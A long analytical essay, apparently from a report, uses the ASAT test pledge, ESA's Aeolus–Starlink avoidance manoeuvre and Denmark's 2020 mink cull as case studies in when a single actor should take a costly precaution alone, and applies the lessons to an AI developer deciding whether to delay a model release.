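Hoel's result depends on each cut being worth less as others cut more. If any single developer could cause a catastrophe, a company's precautions instead become slightly more valuable as its rivals become less likely to cause the disaster anyway. For example, if a careless developer stops, and it had an 8 percent chance of causing the disaster, precautions at every other company become about 9 percent more valuable. This gives the others a small incentive to follow the leader, but the prospect of winning the leader's customers could easily outweigh it.

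### Leading by example in the laboratory

Potters and colleagues ran their game with 192 students in Nottingham, who played 18 rounds in pairs with changing partners. When only the leader knew the return, letting the follower see the leader's choice raised total contributions by 50 percent. The largest change came at the 30-pence return, where the share of leaders who contributed rose from 15 to 75 percent. Followers copied 81 percent of contributions and 92 percent of refusals.

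When both players knew the return, the gain disappeared. At 30 pence, followers copied only a third of the leaders' contributions, and they never contributed if the leader hadn't. When followers could see the leader's choice, leaders contributed somewhat more often (27 percent of the time, up from 16 percent), but followers contributed less often (9 percent, down from 27 percent). Total contributions did not differ significantly.

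For the head of safety, this suggests that a delay will most influence rivals who haven't run her test. If they already know what she knows and are just waiting for someone else to bear the burden, her example gives them little new reason to delay too.

Larger groups look more encouraging. *Leading-by-Example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2021) pooled 14 experiments with groups of three to six, in which each player divided money between themselves and a common pot that benefited everyone. Without a leader, players put in 38 percent of their money on average. When one randomly chosen member gave first, in view of the rest, the average was 51 percent, with leaders giving 60 percent and followers 48. In the 11 experiments that tested groups both with and without a leader, having one raised contributions by 11 to 13 percentage points.

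Leaders earned less than their followers, but giving nothing might not have earned them more. In a common four-player version of the game, each token put in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's estimates imply that when the leader gives one more token, each follower gives about 0.7 more. The leader then gets back 0.4 from her own token and about 0.8 from the followers' tokens, slightly more than she gave up. This assumes that followers are responding to her, rather than everyone responding to how earlier rounds went. Followers also respond less in larger groups. For each extra token from the leader, each follower gives about 0.75 more in groups of three but 0.54 more in groups of six.

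Leadership probably helped in these groups because they stayed together for 10 to 20 rounds, which gave followers a reason to encourage the leader to keep giving. It failed among pairs who both knew the return, but Potters and colleagues kept changing the partners. Frontier developers face the same few rivals year after year, so the fixed groups are the closer comparison. However, unlike a rival developer, no student could take over the leader's customers.

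### The pledge not to destroy satellites

Governments have tried leading by example with much more at stake. In November 2021, Russia fired a missile from the ground at one of its own dead satellites. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* recounts that US Space Command counted more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris that day, and that seven people on the International Space Station sheltered in their capsules. Russia's foreign ministry said the debris threatened nobody, according to the Federation of American Scientists essay *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*. The station had to move to avoid some of the debris the following June.

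Debris from a destroyed satellite is a clear example of a shared risk because it can hit any country's satellites, including those of the country that made it. More than 2,500 pieces of a satellite that China destroyed in 2007 were still in orbit 18 years later, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* (2025).

On April 18, 2022, the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of missiles launched from Earth against satellites. It was the first country to do so, and no international law required it, as the Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted while urging others to follow. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) quotes a State Department statement calling the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties". A country can't secretly blow up a satellite, but an AI company could resume a training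 run without any outsider noticing.

The United States gave up very little by making the pledge. It had not destroyed a satellite since 2008, and the pledge still allows it to develop anti-satellite weapons and use them in a war. The Defense Department supported the idea because debris endangers its own satellites. FAS reasons that Washington would almost certainly not have made the pledge if it had doubted that it could disrupt enemy satellites without more tests. A military planner might object, as the Lowy Institute acknowledges, that it is hard to trust a weapon nobody can fully test, and that a future president might want to be able to test again after a surprise from Russia or China.

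Other countries followed quickly. Canada joined the anti-satellite (ASAT) test ban in May 2022, New Zealand in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* counted 34 followers in 2023, and the Secure World Foundation counted 37 in January 2025. In October 2026, the Lowy Institute still put the number at about three dozen.

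In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling on countries not to conduct such tests. SpaceNews (2023) reported that six months later, advocates were still trying to turn those votes into pledges. Most of the countries that voted yes have never made the pledge themselves.

Only the United States, Russia, China and India have ever destroyed satellites this way. Russia and China voted against the resolution, India abstained, and none of the three has made the pledge. The countries that followed the United States promised not to do something they had never done. Their promises have some value, because a country with advanced missile defenses could adapt them to hit satellites, but Canada's promise didn't make anyone's satellites much safer.

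Russia and China say they want a treaty against placing weapons in orbit. Critics of the anti-satellite test ban object that it doesn't cover developing, deploying or using these weapons. In the Lowy Institute's reading, each side offers binding rules only where it would give up little that it values.

In 2026 the pledge is still only a policy that any administration can drop, because Congress has never made it law. When an American delegate listed seven proposals for responsible behavior in space at UN talks in July, the pledge wasn't among them. In September the United States acknowledged that it has weapons in orbit, and Russia responded that there was still time to prevent an arms race, according to CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026). On December 5 American admiral Samuel Paparo said that China had used a weapon from space for the first time and had tried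 to hide it, according to Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026). The rivalry has moved to weapons based in orbit, which the pledge doesn't cover. The pledge probably didn't cause this move, and a likelier reason is Golden Dome, the American plan to put missile interceptors in orbit.

FAS mentions no destructive test by any country since Russia's in 2021, but that may be luck rather than a sign of success. The Secure World Foundation had counted 16 such tests between 1968 and early 2022, the Arms Control Association reported, or about three a decade. At that rate, five years would pass without a test more than a fifth of the time.

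In 1985, the year an American missile destroyed a weather satellite, Congress barred further tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union also held off. The next year President Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban. Still, the condition gave the Soviet Union a reason not to test, since testing would have freed the Americans to do the same. The 2022 pledge has no such condition, so Russia and China benefit from American restraint whatever they do.

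### A rule for deciding

The considerations so far fit into one inequality. A developer should act alone if:

B + qG > C + rL

Here B is the direct reduction in harm, q is the added chance that others follow, and G is the further gain if they do. C is the cost to the developer, r is the chance that rivals exploit the gap it leaves, and L is the harm if they do. B, G, C and L must be in the same units. A developer that isn't sure the danger is real should reduce B and G to reflect that doubt.

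Because q counts only what the first move adds, it is zero if the rivals were going to delay their models anyway, however many of them later appear to follow. Brandt's curse is a reason to lower the estimate of q further, because the company most tempted to go first is probably the one most optimistic about its rivals. In the example of Hoel's model, before any bargaining, B is the leader's two extra units of cuts, r is close to 1, and L is the one unit that the other country offsets.

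When rivals differ, the developer should calculate qG separately for each and add the results. For the satellite pledge, q was high for countries that had never tested, where G was small, and close to zero for Russia and China, where G was large. The pledge was still worth making because C was tiny, but it is weak evidence that a dangerous rival will follow an example when following would mean giving up a lot.

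The answer also depends on whose gains and losses count. Suppose that for society, delaying a model has a B of 6, a G of 60, a C of 8 and an L of 20, and that r is 30 percent. A public-spirited developer should delay if q is above 13 percent. A selfish developer counts only its own gains and losses. If it receives a fifth of B and G, bears all of C, and loses 10 if rivals exploit the gap, it would delay only if q is above 82 percent. The difference may be larger in practice, because some of the revenue the developer gives up goes to its rivals and isn't lost to society.

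A public-spirited developer isn't always more willing to stop than a selfish one, though, because it also has to count the harm to everyone else if a less careful rival takes the lead. If that harm raises L from 20 to 80, the developer should delay only if q, the chance of being followed, is above 43 percent. If L is 210, it shouldn't delay however likely others are to follow. A selfish company that doesn't want to lose sales can give the same explanation for carrying on.

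## Satellites: the European Space Agency and Starlink, 2019

Some protective actions work even if nobody else acts. On September 2, 2019, the European Space Agency (ESA) moved its Aeolus satellite to avoid a possible collision with a Starlink internet satellite owned by the American company SpaceX. SpaceX had told ESA five days earlier that it had no plan to move, and ESA had heard nothing since. These dates don't support early news reports that SpaceX refused to get out of the way.

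### From the first warning to the burn

Aeolus measured winds from an altitude of about 320 km, where few working satellites fly. Starlink 44 was meant to fly at 550 km, but SpaceX was lowering its orbit to test its propulsion, according to The Space Review's *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night*. *ESA spacecraft dodges large constellation* (ESA, 2019) reports that about a week before Monday, September 2, tracking data from a US Air Force squadron suggested that the two satellites would pass close to each other at 11:02 UTC that day.

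On Wednesday, August 28, ESA contacted SpaceX, which replied within a day that it had no plan to act at that point. The chance of a collision was then about 1 in 50,000, according to a company statement quoted in *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver*. ESA moves a satellite when the chance exceeds 1 in 10,000, a threshold SpaceX called the industry standard, so ESA had no reason to move its satellite that day either.

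The chance of a collision passed 1 in 10,000 on Thursday evening. ESA's controllers prepared to raise Aeolus by 350 meters and shared their plans with SpaceX, according to an ESA statement quoted by Gizmodo. On Sunday, with the chance at about 1 in 1,000, they decided to go ahead. SpaceX's statement gives a final figure of about 1 in 590. The thrusters fired at 10:14, 10:17 and 10:18 on Monday morning, half an orbit before the encounter. This timing was efficient because a burn changes a satellite's height most on the opposite side of the Earth. Aeolus made contact as usual about half an hour after the predicted encounter.

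SpaceX said a bug in its paging system kept the on-call operator from seeing the later messages about the rising risk. Without the bug, the company said, it would have worked with ESA to decide which satellite should move. A SpaceX director also mentioned the long weekend, since that Monday was Labor Day. Only SpaceX can confirm the bug, but ESA's dates fit the rest of the company's account.

The story that SpaceX refused to move its satellite came from treating its Wednesday reply as a response to Sunday's risk. Associated Press' *European Space Agency blinks in game of cosmic chicken* (2019) reported that ESA had acted after SpaceX said it wouldn't move. But Holger Krag, ESA's head of space safety, said that nobody was at fault. In 2021, his colleague Rolf Densing told reporters that "coordination did not work very well", though he added that SpaceX had since become very cooperative, SpaceNews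 reported.

Other coverage exaggerated the maneuver's effect. International Business Times wrote that it prevented the destruction of both satellites, but even at a collision probability of 1 in 590, they would almost certainly have missed each other without the maneuver. ESA's decision was sensible given what it knew on Sunday, but the lack of a collision on Monday doesn't prove that the decision was right.

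### Why ESA could act alone

For ESA, the rule for acting alone reduces to weighing the direct benefit against the cost. Moving Aeolus removed nearly all the danger by itself, whereas the American pledge on anti-satellite tests needed other countries to copy it. SpaceX could not use the move to gain anything from ESA. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, moving is worthwhile if it costs less than a thousandth of what a collision would. Aeolus already fired its thrusters every week to hold its altitude, and the maneuver didn't disturb its work.

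SpaceX got its protection for free, but ESA would have been foolish to risk its own satellite to make SpaceX pay for the fuel.

It also helped that both sides used the same military tracking data and knew the same customary threshold, so a reply of "no plan to act" was easy to interpret when the estimated collision risk was 1 in 50,000.

Operators don't always agree on the risk of a collision. In the spring of 2021, the satellite operator OneWeb cited an early US military estimate of a 1.3 percent chance that one of its satellites would hit a Starlink. LeoLabs, a commercial tracking company, put the chance below 1 in 100,000, less than a thousandth of the military's figure. OneWeb decided it couldn't wait for more data and moved its satellite. SpaceX said that the risk was already insignificant by then and that OneWeb had admitted underestimating the uncertainty in its own forecast. OneWeb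 stood by what it had told the press. Still, the two companies could compare their data beforehand and measure afterward how far apart the satellites had passed, which was more than a kilometer.

### When both sides move

Failing to communicate is especially dangerous in orbit because two operators' avoidance maneuvers can cancel out. If ESA raises Aeolus by 350 meters and SpaceX, without telling anyone, raises its own satellite by the same amount, the two are back on a collision course. The military's radar-based forecasts don't include planned maneuvers, so unless the operators share their plans, each checks its new path against the other's old one and may think it has solved the problem.

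In the ordinary volunteer's dilemma, failures would disappear if protection were free, but they can persist when two volunteers' actions can cancel out. Suppose two satellites will collide unless something changes, and fuel is free. If exactly one moves, both are safe. If both move, there is an even chance that the moves cancel out and the satellites collide. An operator who expects the other to move with probability p is safe with probability p if it stays put and 1 − p/2 if it moves, so the two choices are equally good when p is two-thirds. If both operators move with that probability, neither moves one time in nine. Both move four times in nine, and half of those times the moves cancel out. The satellites therefore collide a third of the time.

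One message about who will move prevents all of those collisions, even if the sender only says it will not move. After ESA's early contact with SpaceX, "it was at least clear who had to react," Krag said. ESA said this contact let it act later without conflict, because it knew the Starlink satellite would stay on its predicted path.

By Monday, though, that message was several days old, and the estimated risk had grown about 75-fold. If somebody at SpaceX had noticed the new figure and moved the satellite without calling ESA, the old reply would have misled ESA. The satellite couldn't move automatically, because SpaceX at the time used its automated avoidance system only on satellites in their working orbits. SpaceX's reply would have been safer if it had promised not to move the satellite without telling ESA first.

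### Agreeing on who moves

SpaceX and NASA formalized that kind of promise in March 2021. Under NASA's *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement* with the company, Starlink satellites move and NASA's spacecraft keep to their planned paths, unless SpaceX reports that its satellite can't dodge. In the OneWeb encounter a few weeks later, SpaceX instead switched off its satellite's automated system at OneWeb's request so that OneWeb could move safely. Either arrangement works if both operators know about it.

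Satellite operators later wrote rules for close encounters. Iridium, OneWeb and SpaceX drafted safety practices in 2022, according to Aerospace America. In 2023 an industry group, the Space Safety Coalition, sorted spacecraft into five classes, from those that can't maneuver to those with people aboard, and set rules for encounters between them, SpaceNews reported. In general, the more capable craft moves. Satcat's *Rules of the Road* describes a software service that builds on these practices. The service names a responsible operator for each encounter and lets operators post their intentions without having to reach each other, which makes a broken pager less of a problem.

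SpaceX also divides responsibility by time. When another operator's satellite passes through Starlink's altitudes, that operator can move first, well ahead of the encounter. SpaceX takes over closer to the time and can still move its own satellite if the other hasn't moved enough. If SpaceX can't find contact details for an operator in a high-risk encounter, it tries other ways to reach them and, if those fail, moves its own satellite, according to its July report to the US communications regulator (SpaceX (2026)).

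No binding law sets right of way in orbit. Soon after the Aeolus encounter, the European Union's space envoy, Carine Claeys, argued against compulsory national or European rules because she feared they would put European operators at a disadvantage (EEAS, *SOS SOS SOS*, 2019). She wanted a common global understanding instead. A paper on orbital safety by the satellite operator Eutelsat (2026) objects to fixed rules because they go out of date and can lock in old technology.

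### One operator does most of the dodging

Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance maneuvers between December 2025 and May 2026, up from 148,696 in the previous six months. Pultarova (2026) calculated the total for the year as more than 355,000 in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. The satellites made 50,666 maneuvers in the second half of 2024, according to Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025). As the fleet grew, SpaceX became more cautious and lowered the collision risk at which a satellite moves, which explains part of the increase. De Selding warned in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that this change makes the trend hard to interpret.

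The satellites now move when the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, a threshold more than 300 times stricter than the usual 1 in 10,000. A fleet this large needs a stricter threshold. If each of those 207,152 encounters had carried a risk just under 1 in 10,000 and SpaceX had ignored them all, it could have expected about 20 collisions in six months.

Outside standing agreements, other operators moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the same period. As in Varian's best-shot case, the party with the most to gain makes nearly all the effort. Here that party is SpaceX, which operates more than 11,000 satellites, well over half of those in orbit. The comparison slightly overstates SpaceX's share, since many of its maneuvers avoided debris, and satellites under standing agreements may have made moves that SpaceX could not count.

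Even this many maneuvers can't remove the risk. Hugh Lewis, a space safety researcher at the University of Birmingham, told Pultarova that each maneuver leaves about a one-in-a-million chance of collision, and that Starlink could reach its millionth maneuver by June 2027. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one collision over a million maneuvers is 63 percent. Another specialist, Tommaso Sgobba, thinks many maneuvers respond to "ghosts", because nobody can predict air drag well enough to tell real threats from noise.

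SpaceX told the regulator that it "cannot maintain long-term space sustainability unilaterally". The company has an interest in saying so, since it wants its competitors to have the same reporting duties, but its figures support the point. In half a year it counted about 164,000 close passes by satellites that had maneuvered without notice, all within four hours of the maneuver, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026). SpaceX publishes its own flight paths every hour, and its example may have persuaded some operators to share theirs, but only about half of those whose maneuvering satellites it met in 2026 did so.

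Chinese and Russian operators often share neither flight paths nor contact details. Five of the ten satellites that Starlink dodged most often were Chinese, and those five accounted for about 7,000 maneuvers. In December 2025, one of nine satellites from a Chinese rocket passed about 200 meters from a Starlink satellite. SpaceX's Michael Nicolls complained that, as far as the company knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with existing operators (*Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says*). The launch company, CAS Space, pointed out that the encounter came two days after launch, after the period that launch checks usually cover. SpaceX's July report lists three encounters with satellites from that launch in which Starlink couldn't reduce the risk as intended because screening and trajectory predictions were inadequate.

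In October 2025, China and NASA worked together to avoid a satellite collision for the first time, though neither shared more than it had to, according to Sayers (2026) in *SpaceX​AI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle*.

### Lowering thousands of satellites

On January 1, 2026, SpaceX announced that it would lower all its satellites at around 550 km to 480 km over the year, Reuters' *Starlink plans to lower satellite orbit to enhance safety in 2026* (2026) reported. Hürriyet Daily News' *Starlink to lower satellite orbit to increase space safety* put the number at about 4,400 satellites. The Sun was approaching the quiet part of its cycle, when the upper atmosphere thins and dead satellites stay up longer. The lower orbit cuts the time a dead satellite takes to fall by more than 80 percent, from over four years. SpaceX coordinated the move with other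 operators and the US military, but the benefit doesn't depend on anyone copying it. In July, Pultarova still gave the fleet's range as 480 to 550 km.

In December the company said it would also bring down about 1,000 satellites because they couldn't meet its new requirement of constant contact with the ground. It gave no date, according to Jiao's (2026) Chinese-language summary of a report in the German newspaper *Die Welt*. The summary mentions a study estimating that a typical older Starlink satellite of 250 kg leaves about 30 kg of aluminum oxide particles as it burns up, which may speed up ozone loss. If all 1,000 are of that type, they would leave about 30 tonnes. One company is thus deciding for everyone how to weigh a risk in orbit against possible harm to the atmosphere.

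These steps also suit SpaceX commercially. Bringing down old satellites frees good positions for better satellites. In April 2021, SpaceX was seeking permission to move 2,825 planned satellites to lower orbits, which it called a safety upgrade. Competitors including Amazon and OneWeb objected, some arguing that the change would effectively shut others out of similar orbits. SpaceX also adds to the danger it works to reduce. It now has US clearance for a network of up to a million more satellites, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026).

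### What an AI developer can borrow

The head of safety with four unanswered letters can't tell from outside whether her rivals are indifferent or have a broken alert system, as SpaceX did with its pager, so she should try another route before concluding anything about them. ESA prepared its maneuver on Thursday and committed to it only on Sunday, when it had better data. She could likewise prepare a delay now, tell the other companies the date she will decide, and run more tests in the meantime.

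If a rival said early on that it would not delay its model, that would help the developer too, because she could stop waiting for it to act. But she has less reason than ESA did to worry about both sides acting, since two developers who both delay generally make everyone safer than one would. Publishing a warning is closer to ESA's situation, because one company might disclose a flaw while another is quietly days away from finishing the repair.

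Unlike ESA's maneuver, her delay would remove only part of the danger, and she might lose customers. The most important difference is that AI developers have no agreed threshold. Suppose she puts the chance of serious harm at 1 in 1,000 and a rival replies that it has no plan to act. ESA could compare such a reply with a known standard, but she can't tell whether the rival thinks the chance is 1 in 50,000 or accepts her figure and considers the risk tolerable. In the first case, the two companies should compare their tests. In the second, they disagree about how much danger a company may impose on other people, which no test will settle.

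She couldn't use ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000 unchanged, because it applies to a single encounter between two satellites with nobody aboard. SpaceX needs a much stricter threshold because its satellites have so many encounters, and a danger that recurs with every new model at every company would need a stricter one for the same reason. But satellite operators adopted their threshold without a treaty, and a developer could publish its own without waiting for a treaty.

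## Pandemic: Denmark kills its farmed mink, 2020

On November 4, 2020, the Danish government announced that it would kill every farmed mink in the country, including the healthy herds. The coronavirus had been spreading on mink farms since June, and a laboratory test had suggested that one variant from the farms might make the first vaccines less effective. Denmark gave up an industry, a much larger sacrifice than the little fuel ESA used to move Aeolus. It did so partly because of a test result that was two days old, and the government turned out to have no legal power to give the order.

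### From three farms to two hundred

Denmark had about 17 million mink on 1,147 farms and produced roughly 40 percent of the world's mink fur. People carried SARS-CoV-2 onto the farms, where it spread fast among the crowded cages. *Emergence and spread of SARS-CoV-2 variants from farmed mink to humans* (Rasmussen, Qvesel and colleagues, 2024) mentions a farm where the share of tested animals with the virus rose from 13 to about 90 percent in four days.

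The authorities tried milder measures first, as Larsen, Fonager and colleagues (2021) recount in *Preliminary report of an outbreak of SARS-CoV-2 in mink and mink farmers*. In June they killed the mink on the first three infected farms. They then relied on hygiene, protective equipment and tests of dead mink, and found no more infected farms for about five weeks, but the virus returned in August. On October 1, with 41 farms infected, the government decided to kill all mink on infected farms and on any farm within 7.8 km of one. A month later, the number of infected farms had reached 207. Inspectors usually found an infected farm only after the virus had spread through the whole herd and reached the people living there.

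Larsen and colleagues estimate that about 4,000 people in Denmark caught a variant that came from mink. In mid-October these variants accounted for about half of the sequenced human cases in North Denmark, the region with the most infected farms. The mink variants didn't seem to make people sicker than other strains did.

Laboratories confirmed Cluster 5, the variant that caused the alarm, in only 12 people and on five farms, all in August and September. It had an unusual combination of changes in the spike protein, the part of the virus that attaches to human cells. The leading vaccines were designed to teach the immune system to recognize that protein.

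### Nine blood samples

Researchers at Statens Serum Institut (SSI), Denmark's institute for infectious diseases, tested whether antibodies from earlier infections still worked against Cluster 5. Fomsgaard and Lassauniere (2020) described the experiment in a two-page note, *Assessing cross-neutralization activity for SARS-CoV-2 spike mutants*, dated November. They took serum from nine people who had caught the virus early in the epidemic, and measured how far they could dilute it and still halve infection in a dish of monkey kidney cells. Eight of the nine samples were 28 to 93 percent less effective against Cluster 5 than against an ordinary strain. Fomsgaard and Lassauniere called the results preliminary and said that a repeat was under way.

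Other health bodies soon summarized the same nine samples differently. The Danish Medicines Agency (2020), in *Implications of mutations in the spike protein of Danish mink-derived SARS-CoV-2 isolates*, calculated an average reduction of 2.6 times, while the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) gave 3.58. The gap comes mostly from one sample, whose score fell from 68 to 5. That sample affects an ordinary average more than the geometric average that the Danish agency used.

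The agency wrote on November 9 that a 2.6-fold difference in this kind of test would typically have low biological significance at best. It thought the first vaccines would probably work about as well as before, though it couldn't rule out failures in individuals, particularly those with a weak response to vaccination. It also noted that the same or similar mutations already occurred, though rarely, in people with no connection to the Danish or Dutch mink outbreaks.

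ECDC's *Detection of new SARS-CoV-2 variants related to mink* (2020), published on November 12, rated the risk to the general population as low, no different from that of other strains. ECDC said it would review this assessment immediately if the concerns about immunity proved right. It advised governments to consider killing mink on infected farms, much less than Denmark had ordered.

### What the government knew on November 4

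The case for the cull rested on two claims. There was strong evidence for the first, that the epidemic on the farms was out of control and infecting people. The second, that mink variants threatened the vaccines, was based on nine blood samples and a reasonable general worry about letting a virus evolve in millions of animals.

SSI had made both claims in a risk assessment on November 3, but in answer to a narrower question than the one the government later decided. The food ministry had asked what would happen if mink farming continued as normal into 2021, and had asked for no proposed solutions. SSI replied that this would be a considerable risk to public health. Most of the mink would have been killed before 2021 anyway, because farmers kill most of each herd for its fur when the season ends. They keep about a fifth for breeding, here some 3.4 million animals, and the irreversible part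 of the decision was mainly about those.

By then nobody had seen Cluster 5 for seven weeks. The main text of the risk assessment gave the number of human cases but not their dates. Sequencing took two to three weeks, so SSI had results from North Denmark only up to mid-October, and it had sequenced about 15 percent of the positive tests there. If 20 people had carried Cluster 5 during the month after its last appearance, the chance of missing all of them would have been 0.85^20, or about 4 percent. With five carriers, it would have been 44 percent. SSI could easily have missed a few cases, but probably not a growing outbreak.

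There were still reasons to worry. Public Health England's *Interim Risk Assessment for Cluster 5 mink-variant SARS-CoV-2* (2020) noted that three of the 12 patients had no direct link to a mink farm, so the variant had passed between people. Nobody had yet tested Cluster 5 against antibodies from vaccinated people. According to minutes written later, SSI's Kåre Mølbak told a meeting on November 2 that in the worst case Denmark could become a new Wuhan.

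Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen told reporters that the risk assessment could not be negotiated or discussed. Five days later, another agency of her government disagreed with its most frightening part. This is how the group with the most alarming of several honest estimates can end up deciding for everyone. Pooling the evidence would have taken about a week. That delay mattered, because the number of infected farms had doubled roughly every 13 days during October, but the government could have kept killing infected and neighboring herds while it waited.

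### Why the variant's disappearance proves little

On November 19 the health ministry said that Cluster 5 had very probably died out, and the government lifted the special restrictions it had imposed in North Denmark two weeks earlier.

The nationwide cull can't have made the variant disappear, because the last known case came in mid-September. Earlier measures may have helped, since the authorities had killed the mink on all five Cluster 5 farms by November 10. The variant may also have died out by chance, as small outbreaks often do, or because it was less fit. *In vitro Characterization of Fitness and Convalescent Antibody Neutralization of SARS-CoV-2* (Lassaunière, Fonager and colleagues, 2021) found that it grew more slowly than an ordinary strain in monkey cells, though that may not hold in people.

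They also repeated the antibody test with new materials and more samples. The reduction was real but usually small. In 13 of 44 samples, the antibodies were at least twice as weak against Cluster 5, and only one sample passed the fourfold threshold for calling a virus resistant. Tests with vaccinated people's blood had mixed results. Lassaunière and colleagues cite one that found a 3.4-fold reduction after the Pfizer vaccine, while Rasmussen and colleagues cite another that found very little after either the Pfizer or the Moderna vaccine.

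The other mink variants are better evidence that the cull achieved something. They persisted on the farms until the mink were killed, and the last human cases appeared in January 2021. Rasmussen and colleagues rule out displacement by the more contagious Alpha variant, because Alpha was still uncommon in Denmark then. This suggests that the mink variants had no advantage in people and depended on farms to keep reintroducing them. That supports the cull, which removed the source, but it is also a reason to doubt that these variants would ever have spread worldwide. Mass testing and a partial lockdown in North Denmark began the day after the announcement, so the variants' disappearance can't be attributed to the cull alone.

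### An order without a law

Ministers made the decision in a video meeting on the evening of November 3. Three law professors, Jensen, Rytter and Vestergaard (2022), reconstruct it in *Retlig vurdering af spørgsmålet om statsminister Mette Frederiksens ansvar i Minksagen*, a legal assessment of the prime minister's responsibility. The cover note dealt only with infected herds and the zones around them. Some participants hadn't read all the papers, but Frederiksen went ahead without a reading break because she considered speed crucial. Nobody discussed whether the law allowed the government to kill healthy mink outside the zones.

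The government had no authority to order all farmed mink killed. Officials at the food agency and its ministry confirmed this among themselves on November 4, but the ministry failed to get the message to the people planning that day's press conference. Two days later the agency wrote to all mink farmers, telling them their animals had to be killed. The government also had no authority for the extra 20 kroner per mink it offered farmers for emptying their farms quickly.

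Frederiksen learned of the problem on November 8, and the food minister, Mogens Jensen, resigned on November 18. The government couldn't get enough support in parliament to rush a law through, so parliament didn't pass one until December 21, almost four weeks after nearly all the mink were dead.

Parliament set up the Mink Commission to investigate. In June 2022 it found that the announcements at the press conference had been grossly misleading and that the instruction to the authorities was clearly illegal. Bloomberg's *Danish Premier ‘Grossly Misled’ the Public on Mink Culling, Probe Finds* (2022) reported that the commission also found that Frederiksen had not knowingly broken the law. She and Mogens Jensen received formal reprimands. Frederiksen said she regretted the mistakes but stood by the decision, according to DW's *Danish PM 'regrets mistakes' in 2020 mink cull decision* (2022).

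Parliament had told the commission not to judge whether the cull was necessary for public health, so its findings don't settle that question. They do show how haste affected the decision. A minister who had asked for the legal basis on November 3 would have learned that the government could continue culling in the zones at once but needed parliament's approval for the rest. Asking parliament would have forced someone to defend the evidence in public before the healthy herds were killed. But the bill needed six weeks, and at October's rate the number of infected farms could have doubled three times in that period.

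### Did anyone follow?

Other governments also responded to mink outbreaks in their own countries. The Netherlands acted before Denmark, deciding in June to kill the mink on infected farms and in August to move its planned end to mink farming from 2024 to early 2021. In July, a Spanish region killed the mink on one farm after 78 of the 90 animals tested were positive. American officials quarantined farms after 11 outbreaks but killed no mink. Sweden, which had about 40 farms, had no plans for a cull when ECDC reviewed these responses in November.

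Ireland came closest to copying Denmark. Later in November, its health officials recommended killing the country's farmed mink, although its three farms had no known infections. In January 2021 Sweden stopped mink breeding for the year but let farmers keep their breeding animals. This allowed farmers to start again later, but it also kept alive some animals that could catch the virus.

In the rule for acting alone, q (the added chance that others follow) seems to have been low for Denmark. This mattered less than it would for an AI developer because Denmark had so many of the world's mink that the direct benefit, B, could be large even if no one followed. Britain's most visible response came on November 7, when it barred entry to non-residents who had recently been in Denmark. Public Health England also described monitoring and tests for people who could still enter. South Africa later faced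 the same kind of travel penalty for reporting a variant.

### The bill and the end of the industry

Denmark killed more than 15 million mink. In January 2021 the government and several other parties agreed on compensation of 15.6 to 18.8 billion kroner, or up to about $3 billion. A temporary ban on mink farming ran until the end of 2022. SSI wrote in 2021 that keeping mink after the ban might bring a health risk "of unknown size", but a year later it judged the risk would be limited in practice. By then, 99 percent of the farmers had already decided not to continue, Nordsøposten reported.

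European fur policy has since changed, mainly because of concern for animal welfare. A petition for an EU-wide ban, signed by more than 1.5 million people, reached the European Commission in 2023. Poland, the largest producer left in the EU, adopted a ban in December 2025 that gives its farms until the end of 2033 to close. These decisions came too late and had too many other causes to count as following Denmark's example.

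### Public service or false alarm

On a generous reading, Denmark paid to protect everyone. Suppose a variant that defeated the first vaccines would have cost the world $10 trillion, and take the $3 billion in compensation as a rough measure of what Denmark gave up. The cull was worthwhile for the world if it lowered the chance of such a variant by at least about 1 in 3,300. Denmark has about 0.4 percent of the world economy, so a government that counted only Danish losses would have needed a reduction of about 1 in 13, and would probably have kept the mink.

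That arithmetic can also mislead, because almost any frightening story can seem to pass a test of 1 in 3,300. Someone who relies on it will act on every alarm, including mistaken ones, unless the evidence must first meet some standard. The less generous reading is that this happened in Denmark, where one institute's preliminary result, about a variant that had already vanished, led within two days to an order that nobody could reverse.

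There is a little evidence that mink were about to produce something worse, which favors the first reading. After Cluster 5, another mink variant appeared with six changes in its spike protein, and Rasmussen and colleagues call the fear of dangerous new variants legitimate. The second reading would be stronger if mink farms elsewhere had stayed infected for years without producing such a variant. Nobody has traced any of the variants that later dominated the pandemic to farmed mink, but with Denmark's herds gone, the remaining farms were a much smaller test of whether mink would produce one.

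Given what was known that day, the government had good reason to end the epidemic on the farms and to stop breeding for 2021. It had much weaker grounds for telling the public that the vaccines were at risk, and for killing healthy breeding animals before anyone had checked the test or the law. The decision to kill the breeding animals is the hardest to judge, because on many farms they would probably have caught the virus within weeks.

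An AI developer rarely has to make that choice, because it can lock a model away without deleting it. The head of safety can recommend stopping work on her model after one alarming test, repeat the test, and restart if the result doesn't recur. She should find out beforehand who at the company has the authority to stop a release. Otherwise her colleagues may spend the following weeks mostly arguing about whether she was allowed to act, rather than investigating the switched-off recorder.

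## Pandemic: South Africa reports the Omicron variant, 2021

On November 24, 2021, South African scientists reported a new coronavirus variant to the World Health Organization (WHO). Two days later, the WHO named it Omicron and Britain restricted travel from southern Africa. Denmark's government had chosen to give up its mink industry, but South Africa only published what its laboratories had found, and other governments penalized it for the warning.

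### From a failed test to closed borders

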